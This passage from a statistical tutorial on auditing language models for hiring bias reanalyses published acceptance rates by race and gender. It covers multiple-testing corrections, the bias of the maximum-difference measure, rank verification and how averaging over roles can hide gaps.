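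The usual proof of this limit requires p-values that are independent or tend to rise and fall together. Cherian and Candès extend the proof to overlapping groups with yes-or-no outcomes, but they assume the auditor knows the reference rate in advance. In an audit like An and colleagues', the reference rate is an average estimated from the same data. Cherian and Candès expect the limit to hold anyway, and in their trials with census data the false discovery rate stayed well below it.

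### The Westfall-Young method

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests. A method published by Westfall and Young in 1993 measures the actual dependence by shuffling:

1. Calculate the gap of each of the six groups to the overall average and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels once, which re-forms all six groups at the same time.
3. Calculate the six standardized gaps in the shuffled data, and keep only the largest, ignoring signs.
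4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Use the value that only 5% of these maxima reach as the threshold for every group.

If the labels are unrelated to the decisions, the chance that any of the six real gaps exceeds this threshold, producing a false positive, is at most 5%. To get a corrected p-value for a group, the auditor counts the number of shuffles, b, in which the largest gap is at least as large as that group's real gap, out of m shuffles in total. As with a single test, Halle and Langaas (2018), in *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates*, add one to both numbers, giving (b + 1)/(m + 1).

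When groups are the same size, their gaps from the common average must sum to zero, so the gaps depend on one another. If one group is ahead by luck, the others must be behind on average. With six groups, any two gaps have a correlation of −1/5.

With two groups, the gaps are always equal and opposite, so testing both is the same as testing one twice. Bonferroni still raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.24 standard errors, while Westfall-Young, which uses the dependence between tests, keeps it at 1.96. With three groups, the Bonferroni threshold is 2.39 and the Westfall-Young threshold is 2.34. With six, they are 2.64 and 2.62, so using the dependence barely lowers the threshold.

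The gain is greater when the tests overlap more. An auditor might test women, men, each race and the six combined groups, which makes eleven tests, although the tests for women and men are the same. The same names appear in every role and for every model. If the auditor shuffles the names once and applies the new labels to all roles and models, the maxima reflect the correlation between results that comes from sharing names. *Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall-Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that for very large numbers of tests, no other method with a single threshold can do noticeably better at the same family-wise error rate. The proof assumes that few effects are real and that the tests depend on one another only within small blocks.

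The method also has a stepwise version, and *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) shows that this is true of such methods in general. After flagging group A, the auditor takes the maximum over the remaining five groups in each shuffle. The threshold falls to 2.56, so group B, at 2.6, is also flagged.

The Westfall-Young method requires exchangeable labels, so the auditor still has to choose correctly between shuffling emails and shuffling names. It also requires subset pivotality, which means that the chance gaps for groups the model treats normally must not depend on whether it treats other groups differently. Without this property, the 5% limit may hold only when no group differs. Here the property holds only approximately, because all the gaps are measured against the same average and the shuffles mix all the groups. The error is small when the acceptance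 rates are within a few percentage points of each other, as in An and colleagues' table.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for a much larger family of tests in *LLM GerryMandering*. They had 13 open models rate the personalities of 10,000 invented Indians and tested 738 pairs of attributes, such as gender identity with sexual orientation, for interactions. Without correction, about 37 pairs would have been significant by chance. The largest groups were more than twenty times the size of the smallest, so without standardizing, the noisy estimates from small groups would have determined the threshold for every pair. After correction, an average of 22 pairs per model remained significant.

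They also showed that such a test can fail if shuffling removes effects other than the one being tested. Shuffling identity labels removes every effect of identity from the data, including the separate effects of each attribute. In simulated data with separate effects but no interactions, one common measure of interaction flagged 66 pairs per dataset when tested this way. It flagged 0.03 pairs per dataset when the researchers instead compared it with simulated data that kept the separate effects.

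### Black women in Llama2-70b

Llama2-70b accepted 28.06% of the applications under Black women's names, 1.07 points more than its average of 26.99%. With 8,000 emails in each of the six groups, and treating emails as independent, the standard error of this gap is

√(0.27 × 0.73/8,000 × 5/6) = 0.45 points.

The gap is therefore about 2.4 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.018. This would be significant at the 5% level if it were the only test. The Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.11, as does the Holm correction, which treats the smallest p-value the same way. The Westfall-Young method gives about 0.10.

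An and colleagues mark this result as significant at the 1% level. They combined p-values from separate roles, which can give a different answer from pooling the emails. They don't mention correcting for the number of groups. A Bonferroni correction for six tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083, so a p-value just under 0.01 would no longer be significant.

### Which tests belong to the family

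The corrected p-value depends on how many tests the auditor counts. For Black women in Llama2-70b's decisions, it is 0.018 with one test, 0.11 with six, and 0.88 with all 48 in the table. The study's four results tables contain 234 such tests because An and colleagues also split the results by education and qualifications.

A workable rule is to include in the family every test that could have led to the same claim. An employer who is considering only Llama2-70b and would object to an unusual rate for any group should count six tests. A researcher who wants to claim that at least one of the five models discriminates should count the tests of all five. If an auditor tries five wordings of a prompt and reports the one with the largest gap, the tests for all five wordings belong in the family. If the auditor instead averages over the wordings, as An and colleagues did, there is only one test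 per group.

The family also includes unreported tests. An and colleagues present white men's low acceptance rate as secretaries as an example of gender stereotypes in GPT-3.5. The p-value for this result is 0.02 on its own but about 0.12 after correcting for the six groups. The study reports testing GPT-3.5 on seven roles, which gives 42 combinations of group and role, and about two of these would be significant by chance at the 0.05 level.

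### The objection that correction hides harm

Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. If a true gap is 2.5 standard errors, an uncorrected test detects it 71% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, this falls to 45% for six tests and 22% for 48, so an auditor could make a model look fair by adding irrelevant tests. A group with a quarter of the data has twice the standard error, so a test would detect the same gap only 24% of the time without correction and 8% with a correction for six tests.

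Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that researchers don't need to correct for multiple tests when each conclusion rests on a single test. If a researcher runs one test for a gap affecting Black women at the 5% significance level and draws a conclusion only about Black women, the false positive rate for that conclusion is 5%, however many other tests the study contains. Correction is needed only for a joint claim, such as "the model treats at least one group differently", because any of several results could support it. According to Rubin, researchers often correct as if they were making a joint claim but then draw only individual conclusions, which needlessly reduces statistical power.

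This is right for a group that the auditor would have reported regardless of the result. But audits often emphasize whichever group has the most extreme rate, which gives the auditor six chances to find an extreme rate. Rubin also notes that a joint test doesn't show which group differs. This is true of a single overall test, but an auditor can use Holm's procedure to identify which groups differ, because it limits the chance of falsely flagging any group.

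Auditors can reduce the loss of power by specifying the important comparisons before collecting data. An auditor concerned about two groups can test those two, dividing the 5% level by two instead of six, and label the other comparisons exploratory. Auditors of language models can also collect more data. About 60% more makes up for the power lost by correcting for six tests, but if the choice of name affects decisions, the extra data should include more names, not just more emails.

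The analysis can also start with a single overall test. The chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps of all the groups, so it can detect several moderate gaps even if none is significant individually. It gives a p-value of about 0.005 for GPT-3.5, again treating emails as independent. For Llama2-70b, it gives 0.21, because only one of the six groups is unusual and the other five add little to the total.

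A significant overall result does not justify testing each group without correction afterwards. If one group's rate is far from the average, the overall test will nearly always be significant, and the other groups then get uncorrected tests. Hommel (1988) describes a stricter rule, closed testing, which flags a group only if the overall test is significant for every combination of groups that includes it. With six groups, each group belongs to 32 combinations. Using a Bonferroni test for each combination gives Holm's procedure.

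Finally, the auditor can report an interval for each gap instead of only whether it is significant. For Llama2-70b's decisions about Black women, the ordinary 95% interval runs from +0.2 to +2.0 points. Replacing 1.96 with the Westfall-Young threshold of 2.62 widens it to −0.1 to +2.3 points, and intervals calculated this way contain the true gaps of all six groups at once about 95% of the time. Readers can see from the wider interval that a gap of 2 points is still possible, which they couldn't tell from "not significant" alone. For a small group, the interval would be wider still, and readers could see that the audit had too little data to rule out harm.

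*A Discrimination Report Card* takes this approach with 97 of the companies from Kline and colleagues' experiment. It gives each company one of four grades, chosen so that only about 5% of pairs of companies are expected to be in the wrong order. It also prints an estimate of the company's racial gap, with the estimate's uncertainty, next to the grade.

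## What the maximum difference measures

An and colleagues summarize each column of their table by the maximum difference between its six acceptance rates, such as 3.78 percentage points for GPT-3.5. This number is easy to understand, but chance errors make it too large on average. It is above zero even when a model treats every group alike, and it grows when the auditor collects less data or adds groups.

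### Measures of spread

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) collects the measures that researchers and software packages use to summarize differences among many groups. The table shows the main ones for two models, calculated from the seven-role data. The ratio has no unit, the variance is in squared percentage points, and the other figures are in percentage points.

| Measure | Calculation | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-70b |
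|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum difference | Highest rate minus lowest | 3.78 | 1.60 |
| Highest-to-lowest ratio | Highest rate divided by lowest | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Largest deviation | Greatest distance of any group from the average | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance of the groups from the average | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Variance | Sum of the squared distances, divided by the number of groups minus one | 2.04 | 0.35 |
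| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | 1.43 | 0.59 |

The ratio divides the highest acceptance rate by the lowest, instead of subtracting the lowest from the highest as the maximum difference does. Its inverse is the impact ratio. When acceptances are rare, the difference can be tiny while the ratio is large. Among applicants whom the prompt calls "not qualified", Mistral-7b accepts 0.31% of Black men and 0.23% of Black women. The difference is 0.08 percentage points, but the ratio is 1.35, larger than any ratio in An and colleagues' main table. Among "highly qualified" applicants, the ratio of the highest to the lowest acceptance rate is 1.01, but the same ratio for rejection rates is 1.78.

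The largest deviation suits an audit that compares each group with the overall rate, as An and colleagues' tests do. The mean absolute deviation describes how far a typical group is from the average. The variance also uses every group but gives more weight to those far from the average. Lum and colleagues found nobody who used the variance to summarize group differences, but included it because its bias has an exact formula.

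Some packages, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT, use the generalized entropy index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. With its parameter set to 2, the index is 0.0012 for GPT-3.5, which few readers could interpret.

### Why equal groups show a gap

If a model accepts all six groups at the same true rate, their estimated rates will still differ a little by chance. The maximum difference is the gap between the highest and lowest of these estimates. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected maximum difference is the standard error of one group's rate times a factor that depends only on the number of groups.

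Engineers use the same factors to monitor variation in manufacturing. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives 1.128 for two groups, 2.534 for six, 3.078 for ten and 3.735 for twenty. Dividing a fixed number of decisions among more groups also raises the standard error. The table shows both effects for an invented audit with 6,000 decisions and a true acceptance rate of 50% in every group.

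| Groups | Decisions per group | Standard error of a rate (points) | Expected maximum difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (gender) | 3,000 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 6 (gender and race) | 1,000 | 1.58 | 4.0 |
| 24 (gender, race and four age groups) | 250 | 3.16 | 12.3 |

An auditor who compared these figures might conclude that the model discriminates by age, even though it treats everyone alike. Lum and colleagues warn of the same mistake in an example where an analyst checks a spam filter's accuracy across 15 age groups and 40 languages. Even if the true differences are the same size, accuracy will seem to vary more by language.

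The maximum difference is also biased when the groups' true rates differ. The estimated gap between the groups with the highest and lowest true rates is correct on average. The maximum difference is never smaller than that estimate, and it is larger whenever another group has the highest or lowest observed rate by chance, so its average can't be below the true gap.

The bias is greatest when all groups have equal acceptance rates. It nearly vanishes when one group's rate is far above the rest and another's is far below, because chance then rarely changes which groups have the highest and lowest rates. An auditor who tries to correct a maximum difference by subtracting the value expected for equal groups will therefore remove too much whenever the groups really differ.

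### Tukey's range test

An auditor can still test whether a maximum difference is larger than chance would produce. The statistician John Tukey's test divides the range of the estimates by the standard error of a single estimate. A University of Washington table gives the thresholds. If six groups have the same true rate and their standard errors are known precisely, the range exceeds 4.03 standard errors 5% of the time and 4.76 standard errors 1% of the time. For two groups, the 5% threshold is 2.77, which is equivalent to the ordinary test's 1.96 because the standard error of a gap is √2 times that of a single rate.

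The next table applies the test to the seven-role data, treating all emails as independent. All figures except the number of emails are in percentage points.

| Model | Emails per group | Expected by chance | 5% threshold | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 24,000 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 2.75 | 1.45 to 4.05 |
| Llama2-7b | 24,000 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 2.44 | 1.14 to 3.74 |
| Llama2-13b | 24,000 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 3.56 | 2.33 to 4.79 |
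| Llama2-70b | 8,000 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0 to 3.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3,200 | 1.97 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 0.65 to 6.91 |

Llama2-70b's maximum difference is only 0.34 points above the value expected if all groups had the same underlying acceptance rate, and its p-value is about 0.20. An auditor who ran an ordinary test on the highest and lowest groups, without accounting for how they were chosen, would get a p-value of 0.02 and report a significant gap. With six groups whose underlying rates are equal, that test produces a false positive 37% of the time instead of 5%.

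GPT-3.5's difference is well above its threshold, with a p-value of about 0.008, but chance alone would typically produce a difference more than half as large. In the 41-role columns, chance would produce a difference of about a third of a point, while the observed differences range from 2.28 to 3.64 points.

The intervals follow from the same thresholds. In 95% of audits, all 15 estimated gaps between two groups are within one threshold of their true values, so the largest estimated gap is also within one threshold of the largest true gap. For Llama2-70b, the lower end of the interval would be negative, so it becomes zero.

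An and colleagues observe that Llama2-70b shows the least variation and suggest that larger models may be fairer. Llama2-70b had fewer emails than the two smaller Llama2 models, so noise inflates its maximum difference more than theirs and does not explain its low figure. But the upper end of its interval is 3.60 points, above the 3.56 observed for Llama2-13b. Llama2-13b also has a larger difference than Llama2-7b, even though it is the larger model.

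### Prompts and names change the threshold

The thresholds in the table depend on standard errors that assume independent emails, and An and colleagues' design departs from this assumption in two ways. One is that the emails share templates, which makes the true chance error smaller than the simple formula gives. The reduction is about a third for Mistral-7b's 41-role data but only about 10% for Llama2-13b. It is unknown for Llama2-70b and GPT-3.5 because An and colleagues published no breakdown by qualification for those models. If it were about a third for Llama2-70b, that model's threshold would fall to about 1.34 points and its 1.60-point difference would become significant.

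Repeated names have the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 wrote 64 emails for each name. If emails with the same name had a correlation of just over 0.007, its threshold would rise above 3.78 points and the result would no longer be significant. Llama2-70b wrote 160 emails per name, and a correlation of 0.01 would raise its threshold from 2.00 to 3.22.

A permutation test can account for both effects without a formula:

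1. Calculate the six acceptance rates and their maximum difference.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the 300 names, giving 50 names to each group and keeping each name's emails together.
3. Recalculate the six rates and record the new maximum difference, whichever groups are now highest and lowest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Calculate the p-value as in any permutation test, from the number of shuffles whose maximum difference is at least as large as the real one.

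The test needs no separate correction for picking the extreme groups, because every shuffle picks its own. It counts only large values, since a maximum difference can't be negative. (Recording the largest deviation from the average instead, after standardizing, gives the Westfall-Young method.)

This test needs the results for each name, so the published group rates are not enough to run it. Shuffling individual emails would roughly reproduce the p-values from Tukey's test. In 5,000 such shuffles, about 1,000 would match or exceed Llama2-70b's maximum difference, and about 40 would match or exceed GPT-3.5's.

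When groups differ in size, the auditor should divide the gap between each pair of groups by its standard error and record the largest result. Otherwise the largest gap will often involve the smallest group just because that group's rate is the noisiest.

### Correcting the variance

A test can show whether a spread is larger than chance would produce, but not how large the true spread is. Lum and colleagues showed that all the measures they examined overestimate the true spread, and in their simulations this bias grew with the number of groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, with true rates that were either all 90% or evenly spaced between a lower value and 90%, and averaged 1,000 runs of each setting.

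For some measures they also had a proof. The mean absolute deviation is too large because chance can push a group's rate up or down, but both errors count as distance from the average and can't cancel. For the variance, they derived the exact size of the bias. Let μₖ be the true rate of group k, Yₖ the estimated rate and σₖ its standard error, and let K be the number of groups. The sum of squared distances from the average Ȳ can be written as

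Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² = ΣYₖ² − KȲ².

Chance error adds σₖ² to the expected value of each Yₖ², so it adds Σσₖ² to the first term. It also makes the average Ȳ noisy, which adds Σσₖ²/K to the second term. The difference is (K − 1)/K × Σσₖ², and dividing by K − 1 gives

expected variance of the estimates = true variance + average of the σₖ².

This bias is the same whether or not the groups differ, so the auditor can subtract it. Lum and colleagues credit the statistician William Cochran with introducing the correction in 1954. If the subtraction gives a negative number, they set it to zero.

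For GPT-3.5, the six rates have a variance of 2.04 squared points, and each has a squared standard error of about 0.60. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a corrected variance of 1.44, or a standard deviation of 1.20 points. The table gives the standard deviation before and after the correction for all five models, again on the assumption that emails are independent.

| Model | Maximum difference | Standard deviation | Corrected standard deviation |
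|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 2.75 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Llama2-7b | 2.44 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama2-13b | 3.56 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Llama2-70b | 1.60 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.78 | 1.43 | 1.20 |

GPT-3.5 has the largest maximum difference, but after correction Llama2-13b has a slightly larger spread. GPT-3.5 ranked first because of its small sample. The data can't establish which of the two treats the groups more unequally, because their corrected variances differ by only 0.2 and GPT-3.5's has a standard error of about 0.9. The correction also depends on accurate standard errors. If emails with the same name are correlated, the auditor has to subtract more.

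### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

Many analysts would use a bootstrap to calculate an interval for the spread, resampling the decisions within each group and reporting the middle 95% of the results. Lum and colleagues tested this method on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups' true rates were either all 80% or evenly spaced from 10% to 90%, and their sizes were either equal or ranged from 10 to 90 people. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 runs.

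| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The uncorrected intervals nearly always miss the true value because the observed rates already contain chance error, and resampling adds about the same amount. For GPT-3.5, resampling single emails would give an average variance of about 2.64, compared with 2.04 in the data and an estimated true value of 1.44. Subtracting the average squared standard error once removes only half of the excess.

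Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the error from both sources. For a group of n people with a true rate of μ, the variance of a resampled rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

or almost twice the usual μ(1 − μ)/n. Their "double-corrected" estimator inserts each resampled rate into this formula, averages the results over the groups, and subtracts the average from the variance of the resampled rates.

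The second correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. American Indians and Eskimos made up only 0.9% of the test data, and people over 85 only 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero in both cases.

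This method works for the variance, but no equally simple correction exists for the maximum difference. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that pick the best of several treatments, explains one difficulty. Its estimator has a kink where the groups' averages are equal, which makes inference hard, especially with a bootstrap. The maximum of several rates has such a kink because a tiny change in the rates can switch which group is highest. An auditor can't know in advance whether the true rates are close to such a point. The intervals based on Tukey's thresholds avoid this problem, but they are wide.

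### Which group is really highest or lowest?

Readers of an audit usually want to know which groups the maximum difference compares. An and colleagues report that Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rates, but a group can also come last by chance.

*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) gives a simple test of whether the top group is truly the highest. The auditor compares it with the runner-up in an ordinary two-sided test, with no correction for the number of groups. In the paper's example, a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, Donald Trump led Ted Cruz by 276 votes to 214, with eleven other options behind them. If the two had equal support, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.006, so we can conclude that Trump was ahead of everyone.

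This test needs no correction for choosing the top group by its result. That choice means the group's lead over the runner-up can't be negative, so only half of the possible chance results remain. The two-sided test already allows for this by doubling the one-sided p-value. The other groups are further behind than the runner-up, and Hung and Fithian prove that the evidence against them is always at least as strong, so they don't require a correction either. The proof covers acceptance counts from independent groups of equal size, and it works the same way for the lowest group.

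The table applies the test to both ends of the seven-role data, treating emails as independent.

| Model | Highest group | Lead (points) | p-value | Lowest group | Shortfall (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | Black women | 0.33 | 0.47 | White women | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Llama2-7b | Black women | 1.01 | 0.03 | Hispanic men | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Llama2-13b | White women | 0.44 | 0.31 | Hispanic men | 1.08 | 0.01 |
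| Llama2-70b | Black women | 0.83 | 0.24 | Hispanic women | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hispanic women | 1.00 | 0.37 | Hispanic men | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Only Llama2-13b's data establish that Hispanic men have the lowest rate. For GPT-3.5, the overall spread is significant, but it is uncertain which groups have the highest and lowest rates. In the 41-role data, Hispanic men have the lowest rate by 1.66 points for Llama2-7b and 1.88 points for Llama2-13b, both more than eight standard errors if emails are independent. For Mistral-7b, White women and Hispanic men are only 0.02 points apart, so either group could have the lowest rate.

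An auditor can also report a range of plausible ranks for each group. *csranks* (2024) describes software that calculates these ranges from the gaps between groups. A group can't rank first if another is significantly ahead of it, or last if another is significantly behind it. With Tukey's threshold, GPT-3.5's only significant gap, out of 15, is between Hispanic women and Hispanic men. Hispanic women could therefore rank anywhere from first to fifth, Hispanic men from second to sixth, and the other four groups anywhere. Llama2-13b's ranking is much clearer, with White women and White men in the first two places, in either order, and Hispanic men fifth or sixth. The ranges have to hold for all six groups at once, so they are more cautious than Hung and Fithian's test, which puts Hispanic men last.

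An exact ranking of many groups is rarely worth reporting. *A Discrimination Report Card* sorts companies into only four grades, yet these grades explain nearly half of the variation in the companies' racial gaps.

### Estimating the gap after choosing the groups

Even if the auditor has identified the right groups, the observed gap between them is probably larger than the true gap, because the auditor chose them for their extreme rates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated it by computing ordinary 90% confidence intervals for whichever candidate came first. The intervals contained that candidate's true value less than 1% of the time when there were no real differences between candidates, 78% of the time when the differences were moderate, and 89% of the time when they were large.

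Wider intervals that hold for all candidates at once solve only part of the problem. In another simulation, one candidate was truly better than the rest by four standard errors. Intervals with a Bonferroni correction contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had come first. Neufeld and colleagues object that such intervals are least reliable when the selection was a mistake. They prefer methods whose guarantee holds for whichever candidate was selected, but concede that this guarantee can be so strict that it leaves hardly any statistical power.

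*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) instead adapts the interval's width to the data. When one candidate clearly stands out, the interval is close to the ordinary one, and candidates near the top get informative intervals too. Several older methods give intervals of the same width no matter how obvious the winner is.

The simplest method that Neufeld and colleagues discuss is to split the data, using one part to choose the groups and the other to measure the gap. Splitting leaves less data for each step, which is a problem when data are scarce, but an auditor of a language model can usually collect more. After finding that Hispanic women and Hispanic men are at the extremes for GPT-3.5, the auditor could run new prompts for these two groups alone. The new estimate would be free of the winner's curse, and an ordinary confidence interval would be valid. If the model reacts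 to individual names, the second run also needs new names.

### The case for the maximum difference

The maximum difference is biased, but unlike an average, it doesn't hide a single group that does badly. Suppose one model accepts 30% of applicants in five groups and 24% in the sixth, while another accepts 30% in three groups and 26% in the other three. The mean absolute deviation is 1.67 points for the first model and 2.00 for the second, so by this measure the first is fairer. But its worst-off group is 6 points below the highest rate, compared with 4 points for the second model. If the auditor added 14 more groups with a rate of 30% to the first audit, the mean absolute deviation would fall to 0.57 points, while the true maximum difference would still be 6 points.

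The maximum difference is easier to understand than the variance. Most readers of an audit can understand that a model accepts 28% of one group and 24% of another, but few know what a variance of 2.04 squared points means. However, the maximum difference alone doesn't show whether one group's rate is unusually low or another's is unusually high. Llama2-70b's maximum difference comes mostly from Black women, whose acceptance rate is 1.07 points above average, while the lowest group's rate is 0.53 points below. Reporting every group's rate alongside the maximum difference avoids this ambiguity.

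No other gap between groups in the audit can be larger than the maximum difference, so it also limits how far apart any two groups can be. If the upper end of its confidence interval is 2 points, no two groups plausibly differ by more than that. An employer who wants evidence that a model treats all the tested groups similarly should therefore look at the upper end of the interval. For GPT-3.5, it is 6.91 points, nearly twice the observed difference, because the audit had only 3,200 emails per group.

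## What an average over many roles hides

An and colleagues average acceptance rates over seven or 41 roles before calculating the maximum difference. A model that favors women for some roles and men for others can therefore have a small maximum difference even if its decisions about each role are heavily biased.

### Four ways to summarize gaps in several roles

Suppose an auditor tests three roles with 1,000 emails per gender in each and gets these invented acceptance rates.

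| Role | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Carpenter | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| Accountant | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The auditor could report any of four numbers:

- The gap in the pooled rate is 0 points, because the model accepts 900 of 3,000 women and 900 of 3,000 men.
- The mean of the role-level gaps is also 0.
- The mean of the absolute gaps, which ignores their signs, is 6.7 points.
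- The largest role-level gap is 10 points.

The pooled gap and the mean gap measure whether one gender does better overall, so the opposite gaps for secretaries and carpenters cancel out in both. The mean absolute gap and the largest gap reveal the unequal treatment, but random error inflates them. With this many emails, a model that treated everyone alike would still have a mean absolute gap of about 1.6 points.

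Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found this kind of cancellation in language models. They showed six models 332,044 job ads from an Indian government portal and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. Llama-3.1 chose the woman 41% of the time. The researchers then adjusted each model's decision threshold so that it chose women for exactly half the ads, which removes the average gap. The models still chose women and men for different occupations. Depending on the model, between 21% and 38% of the chosen women would have had to change occupation to match the men's distribution. This percentage, called the dissimilarity index, is 11% in the invented audit.

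Recent audits often report only gaps pooled across roles. Gao and colleagues report one race gap and one gender gap for each model over about 6,000 entry-level job postings, with no breakdown by role. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, has no significant race or gender gap overall, but it could still favor different groups in different roles.

The matched pairs limit how much the average can hide. Within a role, the gap can't be larger than the share of discordant pairs, meaning pairs in which the model made different decisions. The mean absolute gap across roles, weighted by the number of pairs, therefore can't exceed the overall share of discordant pairs. Gemma-4-31B had 547 discordant pairs out of 24,024, so its mean absolute race gap is at most 2.3 points, compared with a pooled gap of 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B had 3,643, so its limit is 15.2 points, which rules out very little.

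### How to weight the roles

If both groups have the same mix of roles, the pooled gap is the average of the role-level gaps, weighted by each role's share of the emails. Changing these weights can change the pooled gap even if the model's decisions stay the same. In the invented audit, sending 3,000 emails per gender about secretaries instead of 1,000 would change the pooled gap from 0 to +4 points. For an employer whose vacancies are 10% for secretaries, 60% for carpenters and 30% for accountants, the weighted gap would be −5 points.

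An and colleagues wrote the same number of emails for every role, so weighting by roles and weighting by emails give the same result, but neither matches actual employment. Of the 41 jobs in their breakdown by education, 16 require no formal education, ten require a bachelor's degree and only one requires a master's degree. The choice of roles also affects the average, because leaving a role out gives it a weight of zero. Llama2-7b's acceptance rate for Hispanic men is 1.15 points below average across seven roles and 1.92 points below average across 41.

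Weighting matters most when gaps differ strongly between jobs. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to US employers. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for White men in management jobs and 1.7 points lower in office and administrative support. The average gap is 3.4 points if the two kinds of job count equally, but 2.4 if only one job in five is in management. Weighting makes less difference in Kline and colleagues' experiment, where the racial gap is 2.05 points if every application counts equally and 1.87 if every company counts equally, leaving out five companies that contacted hardly anyone.

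Weighting all roles equally is reasonable for describing a model in general. To estimate the effect on real applicants, an auditor should weight each role by its number of applicants. The weights should be the same for every group, or the result will also reflect differences in which jobs each group applies for.

### How stated qualifications change the order of the groups

An and colleagues break down their results by qualification and education. Averaging over qualification levels hides large gaps in opposite directions. The table shows how many percentage points each group's acceptance rate is above or below the average for the same qualification level in Llama2-13b's decisions.

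| Group | Not stated | Highly qualified | Somewhat qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.88 | +1.81 | +2.96 | +0.31 |
| White men | −1.52 | +0.92 | +2.85 | +0.33 |
| Black women | +2.67 | +0.11 | −1.15 | +0.09 |
| Black men | −0.23 | +0.14 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Hispanic women | +1.10 | −0.47 | −1.51 | −0.35 |
| Hispanic men | −2.92 | −2.51 | −2.97 | −0.25 |

Black women's acceptance rate is 4.19 points higher than White men's when the prompt doesn't state qualifications, but 4.00 points lower when the applicant is described as somewhat qualified. Averaged over the four qualification levels, the gap is only 0.2 points.

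The two smaller models show a similar change. Black women rank first in all three models when the prompt leaves out qualifications, while White men rank fourth or fifth. When the applicant is somewhat qualified, White men rank first in two models and second in the third. An and colleagues speculate that the models may have learned a "confidence gap", in which partly qualified women are less likely to apply than partly qualified men, but their experiment can't test this.

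The average is a better summary for Hispanic men. In Llama2-13b's decisions, their acceptance rate is 1.8 to 3.3 points below average at all six levels of required education, and it is the lowest of any group at each level. Most levels combine several jobs, so opposite gaps could still cancel within a level.

The gender gap among White applicants is less consistent in Llama2-7b's decisions. Women's acceptance rate is 3.27 points higher than men's in the one job that requires a master's degree and 0.62 points lower in the ten that require a bachelor's degree. Over all jobs, it is 0.14 points higher. A chi-squared test of whether the gap is the same at all six education levels gives a p-value of about 0.03 if emails are independent. This is weak evidence that the gap varies, because one could run the same test on 15 pairs of groups in each of three models.

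Significance markings can also make gaps seem to vary more than they do. Because only two results are significant, An and colleagues write that Mistral-7b's higher acceptance rate for Black women applies only to jobs that require no formal education or a postsecondary certificate. The rate is 1.18 and 1.12 points above average for these jobs, but also 0.92 points above average for jobs that require a high school diploma or a bachelor's degree. Showing that the gaps differ requires testing the difference between them.

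### The role of secretary

An and colleagues publish results for only one named role, secretary, using GPT-3.5. The six groups' acceptance rates range from 21.5% to 30%, a maximum difference of 8.5 points, compared with 3.78 points over all the roles tested. But the 8.5-point difference is not significant, because each group has only 400 emails. With samples that small, chance alone would produce a difference of about 5.6 points, and the 5% significance threshold is about 8.9.

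An and colleagues interpret the gender gap for secretaries, which is 3.58 points averaged over race, as a stereotype. A stereotype about secretaries would make the gap larger in this role than in others, but women also lead by 2.29 points over all the roles combined. If there were eight roles of equal size, as the email count implies, women lead by an average of 2.10 points in the other seven. The difference between 3.58 and 2.10 is less than one standard error, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap reflects a stereotype about secretaries or a general preference for women.

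Looking for the role with the largest gap increases the error from chance. In the 41-role runs, each group has 3,000 emails per role. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the largest difference between groups in a given role would average 2.3 points for an unbiased model, but half the time at least one of the 41 roles would have a difference of about 4.1 points or more.

### Fisher's method

In their main table, An and colleagues combine the p-values from separate roles with a method that Ronald Fisher published in the 1920s. For n roles with p-values p₁ to pₙ, the test statistic is

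T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

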